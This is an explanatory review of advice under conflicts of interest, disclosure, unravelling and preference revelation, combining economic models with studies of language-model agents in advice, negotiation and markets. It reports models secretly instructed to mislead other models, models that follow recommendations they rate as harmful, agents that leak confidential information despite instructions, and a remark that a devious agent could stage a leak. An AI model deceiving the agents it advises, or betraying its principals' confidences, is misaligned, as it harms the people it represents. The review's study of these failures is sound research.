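Sobel assumed that an adviser who shares the listener's interests tells the truth. Morris dropped that assumption and found that such an adviser may also lie. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she tells the policymaker this, he will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken, only so that he will listen to her later.

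This is because, as the table above shows, the biased adviser says "buy" more often than the aligned one whenever the adviser's messages carry any information in Morris's first round. Saying "buy" therefore always damages an adviser's reputation and saying "do not buy" always improves it, whether or not the advice turns out to be right. Even an aligned adviser that has found a good product loses reputation by recommending it.

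With the numbers used here, an aligned adviser has little temptation to suppress a recommendation. If the shopper expects aligned advisers to be honest, the adviser gains by doing so only if the second decision matters about 26 times as much as the first. That ratio would be unusual for two purchases, but less unusual when a minor recommendation today affects whether anyone listens to the adviser on something important later.

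When advisers care enough about looking unbiased, their messages end up carrying no information. Aligned advisers say "do not buy" more often, which makes "buy" look even more suspicious, until biased advisers have no reason to say it either. Morris notes that concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the parameter values.

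An adviser that could prove it was aligned would not need to show this through its recommendations, so verifiable disclosure removes an honest adviser's motive to distort them.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

All these calculations assume that listeners discount advice correctly once they know the adviser's interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people usually discount too little. According to the paper-summary site AcaWiki, people in their experiment estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing them from a distance for ten seconds. They were advised by people who had better information, some of whom gained when the estimates were high. Disclosing this conflict could also make the advice more biased.

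Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have warned people. They may also expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate further to compensate, as the adviser with a bias of 0.05 does when the listener starts subtracting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports follow-up studies of both explanations.

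*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) replicated the basic result with 97 pairs of people in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while advisees saw only nine of the dots. An advisee earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the true number. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

| | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
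|---|---|---|
| Average advice, dots above the truth | 29 | 92 |
| Average estimate, dots above the truth | 14 | 100 |
| Advisees within 10 dots of the truth | 27.5% | 13.0% |
| Advisee's average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |
| Adviser's average earnings | $3.53 | $6.09 |

The differences in advisees' accuracy and earnings could be due to chance, but the increases in biased advice and overestimation are much clearer. Disclosure also led advisees to rate the advice as less trustworthy and their advisers as less honest. Yet their estimates averaged slightly above the advice, so on average they did not discount it. People's stated trust in an adviser can differ from how far they act on its advice.

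Individual reactions to disclosure vary a good deal. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) point out that some people discount the advice too heavily. This can also hurt them, since an adviser with a conflict of interest may still give good advice. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2011) found that disclosure could hurt people when the conflicted advice was not biased, but helped when unbiased advisers were also available.

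Disclosure often reveals the direction of a bias but not its size. An advisee who hears "I earn more if your estimate is high" knows to adjust the advice downward, but not by how much. A general warning that language models can have motives other than accuracy doesn't reveal even the direction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared such a warning with one that also let readers know which way to correct, by naming the position the model had been instructed to promote.

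Researchers disagree about how far laboratory results apply outside the lab. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Others argue that feedback and sanctions make disclosure more useful in practice than it is in a single anonymous exchange. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments that support disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They argue that conflicts of interest in medicine remain dangerous after disclosure.

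### When hiding a bias conveys more

Disclosure can also do harm even when everyone reasons perfectly. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare requiring an adviser to reveal its bias with letting it reveal the bias only through cheap talk. In many cases both sides do better without the requirement. Hiding the bias allows a more biased adviser to communicate more precisely. If advisers are biased in opposite directions, less biased ones may also communicate more precisely.

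A variant of the hotel example shows how this can happen. Suppose a site is equally likely to earn commission from the Aurora or from its rival, so it wants the estimate of the Aurora's quality to be either 0.25 too high or 0.25 too low. If the site has to reveal which hotel pays it, the listener learns nothing else from it, because a known bias of 0.25 is too large for any message to be informative.

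A site whose bias is hidden can inform the listener by saying "good" or "poor". The Aurora's promoter says "good" when quality is above 0.25, and its detractor does so only when quality is above 0.75. The listener cannot tell which one is speaking, so it estimates quality at 0.69 after "good" and 0.31 after "poor". Its average squared error is about 42% lower than if it had heard nothing, and both kinds of site also do better. "Good" is informative because it might have come from a detractor, and it would be uninformative if the listener knew the speaker was a promoter.

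The result depends on the listener being unsure whether the adviser is a promoter or a detractor. If the listener already suspects that every booking site wants to promote hotels, a promoter's praise carries no weight, because the listener doesn't think it could have come from a detractor.

*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert that can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and that may not know the answer. If the decision-maker knows that the expert is biased upwards, she takes silence as a sign that the expert is hiding bad news. When the expert is silent because it doesn't know the answer, her estimate is too low. Mandatory disclosure of the conflict then hurts her if the expert's bias is small.

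### Advisers who can refuse a conflict

In the experiments where disclosure backfired, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment, with 101 new pairs, advisers could choose to earn either $5 if the advisee's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

Among advisers who knew that the advisee would not learn their choice, 63% took the conflicted scheme, compared with 33% of those who knew that the advisee would learn it. Advice was too high by an average of 62 dots without disclosure and 8 dots with it. The share of advisees within 10 dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%, and their average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

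Disclosure worked mainly by changing the advisers' incentives. Advisers who accepted the conflict inflated their advice by an average of 52 dots even when they had to disclose it, while those who refused the conflict gave advice that was slightly too low. After disclosure, advisees also correctly trusted unconflicted advisers more than conflicted ones.

Money alone doesn't explain the advisers' choices. Those who refused the conflict earned an average of $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and most who refused gave ethical reasons. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory, and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose.

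For a booking agent, the effect would depend on the company that sets its commissions, because the agent cannot refuse a conflict of interest built into its instructions. The company may avoid the conflict if customers would otherwise see the commission and go elsewhere, but it may care less than these volunteers did about seeming ethical.

### Whether language models discount interested advice

Language models can take an adviser's interests into account when those interests are easy to see. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenarios in which someone recommended a product, treatment or property. The speaker ranged from a stranger to a loved one and stood to gain between nothing and $1,000. The researchers asked each model how trustworthy the speaker was, how much the incentive mattered and how good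 the option was likely to be.

They then fed the first two answers into a Bayesian model of advice and compared its prediction with the third. In that model, the speaker weighs the listener's benefit against its own, and the listener works backwards from the recommendation to what it implies about the option. The correlation between the prediction and the third answer was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, out of a maximum of 1, but lower for the reasoning models o1 (0.71) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33). A high correlation means that a model's judgements are consistent with one another under Bayes' rule, though its initial view of the speaker may still be wrong.

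The models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave three of them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. All the correlations fell below 0.2, and some were close to zero. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the best correlation was only 0.31. The models also did worse with longer transcripts, perhaps because the other material distracted them from the sponsorship.

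These models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble when they have to act. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or select a code change that fixed a security flaw. They received advice from another model that had been secretly instructed either to help or to mislead them.

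Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised success by 20 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 41. There were only 24 tasks, but all six models did substantially worse with malicious advice.

The models could usually identify a bad action, yet often took it when an adviser recommended it, so poor judgement of the advice does not seem to explain their behaviour. When asked to rate recommended actions from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users may have made them too trusting. Because the adviser's aim was secret, the experiment tests whether models can infer an adviser's interests from its advice, not how they would respond to explicit disclosure.

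A warning that the advice might be helpful or manipulative restored 18 points of the loss on average, but had almost no effect in the coding tasks. A more elaborate remedy restored 36 points. In separate contexts, the model identifies the action the adviser is recommending, gives that action a rating v for how good it is, and decides what it would do without advice. The agent then updates a score for the adviser by Bayes' rule, treating (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of that rating if the adviser is benevolent. The score moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian result, and moves less when the rating is close to zero. If the adviser's recommendation differs from the model's own choice, the agent follows the adviser only when the adviser's score exceeds an estimate of the agent's own success rate.

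When advisers were helpful, however, the remedy lowered success by 17 points and the simple warning lowered it by 16. If an adviser's score starts at 0.5, one suggestion rated 0.54 raises it only to about 0.57. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would still ignore the adviser, and would need four such suggestions in a row before following it. Two of the three kinds of task involved only a single decision, so a helpful adviser had little chance to show that it was helpful.

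## Choosing what to disclose and to whom

Agents often decide whether to reveal their preferences. Suppose the traveller has an early hospital appointment, and her agent is deciding whether to tell the booking site that she must stay nearby. If the site uses the information to find her a suitable room, she gains the equivalent of 30 euros. If it uses it to charge her more, she loses 50. Telling the site is worthwhile on average only if her agent thinks the chance of fair treatment is above 50/80, or 62.5%. The site might also pass the information on to advertisers or insurers, which would raise this threshold.

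The agent can limit the damage by revealing less. *Full disclosure* would tell the site the most the traveller would pay for each hotel. *Coarse disclosure* would give it only a summary, such as her ranking of the hotels, which helps the site choose one but doesn't show how much she would pay. The agent could also say nothing, though the site may draw conclusions from that too.

### What silence reveals

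Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the standard argument that a seller may be unable to hide bad information by staying silent, which economists call *unravelling*. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can withhold data or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, the buyer assumes that the withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

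Suppose auditors score each booking agent on how closely its instructions match its customers' interests. The score is 90, 60 or 30, each equally likely. Every agent has a signed certificate of its score and can show or withhold it. It chooses whichever option leads customers to believe its score is higher.

If all agents stayed silent, customers would take silence to mean the average score, 60. An agent that scored 90 therefore does better by showing its certificate. Only agents that scored 60 or 30 then stay silent, so customers take silence to mean 45, and an agent that scored 60 does better by showing its certificate too. That leaves only the agents that scored 30 silent, and customers correctly infer their score. An agent also gains nothing by proving only that its score is at least 60. Customers assume the score is exactly 60, because an agent that scored 90 would have proved that instead.

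The argument holds only if disclosure has little or no downside. By showing its certificate, the agent that scored 60 raises customers' estimate from 45 to 60. If the certificate costs as much as 20 points are worth to the agent, it may prefer to stay silent, like the agents that scored 30. An agent that discloses its preferences risks being exploited, and the expected loss may be much larger than the price of a certificate.

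Customers must also know that the evidence exists. Suppose auditors have scored only half of the agents, and the others can't prove that they have no certificate. Agents that scored 90 or 60 still disclose, but the silent agents now include those that scored 30 and the unaudited agents, whose average is 60. Customers therefore expect a silent agent to score 52.5. They overrate agents that scored 30 by 22.5 points and underrate unaudited agents by 7.5 points on average.

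Announced preferences often fail a third condition, that the disclosure be verifiable. If agents could announce their scores without proof, they would all announce 90, and customers would go back to assuming 60. Some evidence about an agent's preferences can be checked, such as a commission contract, but it is rarely conclusive. The contract shows what a site earns from each booking, but not how heavily its agent weighs that income against the risk of complaints. The site could also publish its agent's instructions, but customers would need a way to check that the agent runs on them.

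Finally, customers must know what a silent agent would want to hide. Every booking agent wants a high alignment score, so silence suggests a low one. If travellers could prove their budgets, those with small budgets would do so, and sellers would take silence as a sign of a larger one. But when a traveller doesn't say whether she prefers a sea view or a quiet room, the site has no reason to assume either.

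### Showing and hiding opinions on a network

An agent in a group may care more about what the others end up wanting than about how they see it. In *Strategic Disclosure of Opinions on a Social Network* (2017), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues study this with *influence games*. Each agent has a yes-or-no opinion on each issue, which can represent a preference between two options, and a network specifies who influences whom. In every round, each agent chooses which of its opinions to show or hide, but it cannot lie. It then changes its opinion on an issue only if all its influencers who are showing an opinion on that issue disagree with it. All agents revise their opinions at the same time.

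Grandi and colleagues focus on two kinds of goal. An agent with a *consensus goal* wants a particular group to reach agreement at some point and keep it forever. An agent with an *influence goal* wants the group to end up following the agent's opinion in every round.

Suppose Ann prefers the Aurora, while Bob and Jesse prefer its rival. Ann influences both of them, and Bob also influences Jesse. Ann can make Jesse prefer the Aurora, whatever the others do, by always showing her preference. Only Ann influences Bob, so he switches in the first round. Jesse switches by the second round, because by then nobody influencing Jesse prefers the rival. If Ann influenced only Bob, he could prevent her from changing Jesse's preference by always hiding his own.

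A strategy that succeeds whatever the others do is called a *winning strategy*, and few agents have one. Grandi and colleagues prove that an agent has one for reaching consensus with those it directly influences if no agent has more than one influencer and influence never runs in a circle. The agent keeps showing its opinion. The consensus may not be on its original opinion, however, because it may first adopt its own influencer's. An earlier version of the work, *Strategic disclosure of opinions on a social network* (Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel, 2016), shows that an agent cannot guarantee another agent's opinion from every starting point if someone outside its control also influences that other agent.

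Hiding an opinion can end a deadlock like the one between Isabella and John, who kept swapping preferences about the Monet because each copied the other at the same time. If Isabella shows her preference while John hides his, he adopts hers and she has no reason to change. The 2017 paper proves that two agents who influence each other and both want consensus always have an equilibrium of this kind. They still have to coordinate on who hides, because if both do, neither preference changes.

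Hiding an opinion can also increase an agent's influence. In another example from Grandi and colleagues, four agents stand in a line, each influencing the next, and the second wants the fourth to end up sharing its opinion. The first always shows its opinion, and the third hides its opinion only when the first three agree.

| What the second agent does | Opinions at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
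|---|---|---|---|
| always shows its opinion | no, yes, no, yes | no, no, yes, no | no, no, no, yes |
| hides it in the first round | no, yes, no, yes | no, no, no, no | no, no, no, no |

The second agent starts with "yes" but is about to copy the first agent's "no". If it shows its "yes" in the first round, the third agent copies it, and the fourth then copies the third. By then the first three all think "no", so the third hides its opinion and the fourth stays at "yes". If the second agent hides its "yes", all four agree after one round, which is a better outcome for it.

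The 2016 paper also considers a group in which everyone influences everyone else and all want to agree on "yes". In one equilibrium, agents who think "yes" show their opinion and agents who think "no" hide theirs. Everyone then adopts "yes" if at least one agent held it at the start.

Unlike Milgrom's buyer, agents in these games infer nothing from silence. In this equilibrium only dissenters hide their opinions, so an agent that knew the strategies would know exactly who disagreed. This issue doesn't arise in the 2017 model, which assumes that everyone knows everyone's opinions, even hidden ones, so hiding an opinion means choosing not to influence others with it. *Games of Influence*, a later journal article, covers both versions.

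Finding the best strategy can be very hard, even for a computer. Ten agents with five issues can be in about 10³⁰ states, counting both their opinions and which ones they disclose. If strategies may depend on the whole history of play, Grandi and colleagues' method for deciding whether an equilibrium exists can take time triply exponential in the size of the game. This is an upper bound, so a faster method may exist, but real agents are unlikely to solve large influence games exactly.

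### When listeners may pass information on

A listener can also repeat what it hears to someone the sender would not have told. *Reasoning about the Impacts of Information Sharing* (Bisdikian, Cerutti and colleagues, 2013) models a sender that takes this into account. For each recipient, the sender chooses a *degree of disclosure* between 0 (nothing) and 1 (the whole message). Anyone who passes the message on may disclose less of it. In the paper's example, the sender discloses to degree 0.7 and the recipient passes on what it received to degree 0.5, so the next agent learns the original message to degree 0.35.

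The sender then estimates what each eventual recipient could infer, since a message can reveal more than it states, and how much good or harm would follow. Bisdikian and colleagues give the example of data from a motion sensor. The wearer may want a doctor to use the data to estimate calories burned, but it could also show others when the wearer is asleep. Likewise, if the traveller's agent mentioned only the street where she wants to stay, an advertiser that later received the request could infer from the nearby hospital that she was ill.

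Their worked example concerns two British spies in France, James and Alec. British Intelligence knows that Germany is about to invade France and considers telling the spies only that a European country will invade. This would help them recruit agents, a benefit valued at 25,000. In the model, one of two harms then follows, either a spy's capture, a loss of 10,000, or a leak that damages the government's credibility, a loss of 100,000.

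| | James | Alec |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he works out it is Germany | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of the smaller harm if he works it out | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of the smaller harm if he doesn't | 90% | 60% |
| Expected harm | 19,000 | 53,200 |

British Intelligence should therefore tell James but not Alec. James is much more likely to guess the secret, but he is loyal, so guessing it makes him no more dangerous. Bisdikian and colleagues report his expected harm as 10,000, but their formula gives 19,000. Both figures are below 25,000, so the decision is the same.

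The model takes these estimates of trust as given, and Bisdikian and colleagues name the beta reputation system as one possible source. Relying on it would be risky if the spies' past work had never tested their loyalty. The model's rule for information that reaches someone by two routes is also hard to defend. It limits what the final recipient learns to the smaller of the two degrees to which the sender originally disclosed the message. If the sender tells one intermediary almost everything and another almost nothing, and both pass on all they know, the rule implies that the final recipient learns almost nothing. The recipient would actually have the fuller message, and might learn still more by combining the two. Bisdikian and colleagues assume that intermediaries don't draw inferences before passing messages on, but they plan to relax this assumption.

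Language models don't consistently disclose more when they have better evidence that disclosure is safe. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) compared how much ten models disclosed when a text merely claimed that their environment was secure and when technical evidence confirmed it. Seven models disclosed more when they had the technical evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose the most, from about 0.24 to 0.64. The other three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. An agent weighing benefits against risks would have no obvious reason to disclose less on learning that its information was safer.

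### Leakage

An agent may also reveal information it was supposed to keep private, without weighing the consequences. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models do this in 200 simulated negotiations over matters such as budgets and university admissions. In each, three to seven agents tried to agree on a proposal within ten rounds. They could message each other privately or as a group, and make, accept or reject proposals. Every agent had some information it could share and some that could hurt it if others found out.

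The private information mattered to the task, so agents could not ignore it. In a negotiation over renewable energy, for example, one agent needed a quick deal because of a planned data centre, which a confidentiality agreement forbade it to reveal. While pressing another negotiator to hurry, it mentioned that a very large project was coming.

Juneja and colleagues ran the negotiations under two conditions. In one, agents had to work out which information was sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed what they must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing it. GPT-5 then judged from each transcript whether a reader could infer each private item, fully or in part.

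| Model | Private items leaked without privacy instructions | Private items leaked with privacy instructions | Leaked in full with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Explicit instructions lowered leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were hints rather than outright statements. For example, an official with a personal stake in a project remarked that its success would help his finances and career.

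The leakage rates for agents without privacy instructions are hard to interpret. Nobody had told these agents which items were private, and sharing some of them could help the group reach a deal, so some of what the study counts as leakage may have been sensible disclosure. This explanation doesn't apply to agents that had a list of what to keep private. The judge may still have overcounted leaks, because each question it answered stated the secret, and another negotiator who didn't know what to look for might have missed the same hint.

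Keeping information private might also make agreement harder. Proposals tended to meet more of a task's requirements when the agents had leaked more, although the leaks may not have caused the improvement. GPT-5 leaked the least and generally met the most requirements, so the trade-off is not fixed. Full agreement was rare with every model. GPT-4 reached it most often, in 13.5% of negotiations without privacy instructions and 9.2% with them, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

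In more recent tests using party games, models gave away secrets even when this helped their opponents. In Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word, and they try to show one another that they know it without revealing it to the remaining player. *SocialGym* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini said the word during the discussion in 68% of its games as an informed player, and GPT-4o did so in 96%. In Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location, the six models that disclosed the location most often, including GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Gemma, were the first to name it in 11% to 78% of games. MAGPIE tested models from 2025 or earlier, and several of the worst performers in these games are small or old, so neither set of figures gives a leakage rate for the strongest current systems.

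A leaked preference can be better evidence than an announced one, because the speaker did not choose to reveal it to influence the listener. A devious agent could exploit this by staging a leak.

Instructions prevent only some leaks, so people may prefer to withhold the most sensitive information from their agents. A traveller who would pay up to 200 euros for a room could tell her agent that her limit is 150. The agent then can't leak the higher figure, but it may turn down a room at 170 that she would have taken.

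## How other agents use disclosed preferences in bargaining and markets

An agent that learns another's true preferences can use them to find a deal that is better for both, or to take a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a hotel would rent out a room for anything above 120 euros and a traveller would pay up to 200. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, by 80 euros in total. If the hotel's agent learns the traveller's limit, it knows that a deal is possible, but also that it can ask for 199 euros.

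Agents built on language models have already bargained over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The agents then bargained in a Slack channel without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

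Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each agent had an even chance of running on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

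One agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. Another agent offered it a broken folding bike for about $75, and they settled on $65. Anthropic did not vary what the agents knew about each other, so nobody can tell whether the announcement raised the price.

### An experiment with three levels of disclosure

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated markets repeatedly, varying how much the agents knew about one another. They tested ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, all the agents in a market were copies of the same model. The agents were instructed to pursue only their own gain.

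| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading resources | the agent's own values | which resources the other agent values more | the other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining over a price | the agent's own cost or value | whether any price would benefit both | the other agent's exact cost or value |
| Auction | the agent's own cost or value | rankings of the buyers by value and the sellers by cost | everyone's exact costs and values |

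In the trading and auction markets, the researchers scored each outcome by the agents' combined gains, as a percentage of the most they could have achieved. In bargaining, any agreement produces the same combined gain, so the score measures how evenly the agents split it. If the seller's cost is c, the buyer's value is v and they agree on price p, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

With a cost of 30 and a value of 70, a price of 50 scores 1, a price of 60 scores 0.75 and a price of 68 scores 0.19. Failing to agree scores 0.

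They also scored the best mutually beneficial offer that either agent made, whether or not the other accepted it. In the auctions, they scored what the agents would have gained if every profitable pairing had led to a trade. A large gap between this score and the actual outcome means the agents found a good deal but did not complete it.

### Trading resources

In the basic trading market, each of two agents has plenty of one resource and prefers the other. They can exchange up to eight messages to talk, propose a swap or accept one. The researchers built 90 such markets.

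In one example, agent A holds three units of X and one of Y, and values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55. Agent B holds one unit of X and three of Y, and values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5. Suppose B proposes to swap three Y for three X, and A replies that it will give only one X for the three Y.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
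| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Erdogan and colleagues call A's reply an *extractive counteroffer* because it increases the proposer's gain while reducing both the other agent's gain and the combined gain. B should still accept it if the only alternative is no deal, so A can quadruple its gain while reducing the combined gain by a third.

Such offers are safer when A knows B's exact values. If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it can be sure that B would gain by giving up Y for an equal number of X, but not that B would give up three Y for one X. If B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, it would lose 80 on that trade and refuse. Knowing B's actual values, A can work out that B would still gain 80.

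A conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers selected as an illustration, followed a similar pattern. The agents swapped one unit for one when they knew nothing about each other's values, and achieved half of the maximum combined gain. With rankings, they swapped two for two and achieved all of it. With exact values, one agent gave one unit and received two, which increased its own gain, but the combined gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

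Across all 90 markets, however, moving from coarse to full disclosure raised Sonnet 5's combined gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum. GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, and Grok 4.3 also did better. But GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8% and GPT-5.1's from 97.2% to 88.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse. One likely reason is that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already finding nearly the best trades from the rankings, so exact values could hardly help them find better ones but could still help each agent demand more.

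Extractive counteroffers became more common with some of the models whose combined gains fell. In the 30 markets where the second agent to speak had more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol's extractive offers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation, and Opus 5.5's rose from 0.63 to 1.13. Full disclosure raised the gains of GPT-6 Sol's second agent by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered those of its first agent by 22.5%. But the number of extractive offers doesn't determine the outcome, since GPT-6 Luna also made more of them in every group of markets and its combined gains still rose.

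Exact values were much more useful when the agents had more to trade. In markets with ten resources, full disclosure led to higher combined gains than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models, while GPT-6 Sol's gains barely changed. GPT-5.1, whose gains were lower with full disclosure when there were two resources, rose from 63.8% of the maximum with coarse disclosure to 80.4% with full disclosure. With ten resources, there are far more possible swaps, some transfers reduce the total, and a ranking is less helpful for choosing among them.

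Conversation can partly replace disclosure. Extending negotiations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's combined gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started out knowing only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. Eight of the ten models gained more from the longer conversation when they started with less information. This test used only six markets, and the improvement varied from one message limit to the next.

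### Bargaining over a price

The agents in the bargaining experiment negotiated only over price, so they had nothing to discover except whether a deal was possible, and the experiment mostly shows how they divide a known gain. A seller and a buyer took turns for two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. Each model played 30 negotiations at each message limit and level of disclosure.

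With six messages, full disclosure improved the scores of seven models. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

Full disclosure raised the agreement rate of Grok 4.7's agents from 80% to 100%, but the deals became very lopsided. Under full disclosure, sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. The agents had considered fairer deals, since the score of the best offer on the table rose from 0.79 to 0.97.

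Erdogan and colleagues describe this as an advantage of moving first. However, every negotiation had an even number of messages, so the agent that started also had the last chance to make an offer. In theory, that is a large advantage when both sides know each other's limits. The other agent can only accept or get nothing, so it should accept any price that leaves it slightly better off. GPT-5.1's behaviour fits this explanation. It used the last possible offer in 5 of 30 negotiations under coarse disclosure and 17 of 30 under full disclosure. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than it had in its previous offer.

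The two-message game is the simplest case, because one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. In completed deals, GPT-5.1 sellers who named the price took an average of 68.8% of the gain with coarse disclosure and 97.3% with full disclosure. When the buyer named the price, full disclosure cut the seller's average share from 27.4% to 0.4%.

The researchers also tried giving exact information about the buyer's limit to the seller alone. In two-message games where the seller named the price, sellers gained more than under coarse disclosure with all ten models. When the buyer named the price, sellers were no better off with nine of the ten, since they couldn't use the information to make an offer.

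### Auctions

Agents in the auctions could not talk or revise their prices. Three buyers each submitted a bid and three sellers each submitted an asking price, all at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

Full disclosure lowered combined gains for nine of the ten models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash the exception.

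| Model | Share of maximum gains, coarse disclosure | Share of maximum gains, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents' prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have achieved over 99% of the maximum under either level of disclosure. Full disclosure led sellers to ask for more with every model, and buyers to offer less with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, so many profitable pairs failed to trade.

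Suppose a single buyer values an item at 70 and a seller's cost is 30. If each knows only its own figure, the buyer might bid 60 and the seller might ask for 40, both for fear of losing the trade, and they trade at 50. Once they know each other's figures, the buyer may bid 35 because the seller could still profit at that price, while the seller may ask for 65 because the buyer could still profit. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 40. Any price from 30 to 70 would be an equilibrium if both submitted it, but they can't tell from the values alone which one to choose.

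The results for different markets support this account. The losses were largest where even the least valuable efficient trade offered a gain of 35 to 50, leaving traders a lot to bargain over. Where that trade offered a gain of only 2 to 8, full disclosure increased the number of completed trades for several models, including GPT-6 Sol. In a smaller test with four models, only one side received exact values. Sellers' share of the gains fell when only buyers had these values and rose when only sellers did, so the informed side used the information.

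### Mixed models and a mediator

People who delegate bargaining to agents will often use different models, so results from copies of one model may not carry over. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with every pairing of four of the ten models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1).

The trading results mostly resembled those for models trading with copies of themselves. Full disclosure raised combined gains by 10.8 to 23.8 points when Sonnet 5 traded with Grok 4.3, both of which had also gained from it in the earlier setting. When GPT-5.1 traded with Gemini, full disclosure lowered combined gains by 9.6 points where one side had more room to extract, and hardly changed them where both had the same room.

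In bargaining, full disclosure helped every pairing when the possible gain was at most 15, but it hurt all three pairings that included GPT-5.1 when the possible gain was above 35. In auctions, full disclosure lowered gains for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. Gemini benefited from full disclosure in auctions where all the agents were copies of it, but not when the other side used a different model.

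In the 30 trading markets where the second agent had more room to extract value, a third copy of the model also served as a mediator. It proposed a single trade to maximize the combined gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator had exact values, it came close to the maximum combined gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models tested did better with coarse disclosure than with full disclosure. Direct negotiation worked better than mediation when the mediator had only rankings or less, because the agents could learn from each other's replies.

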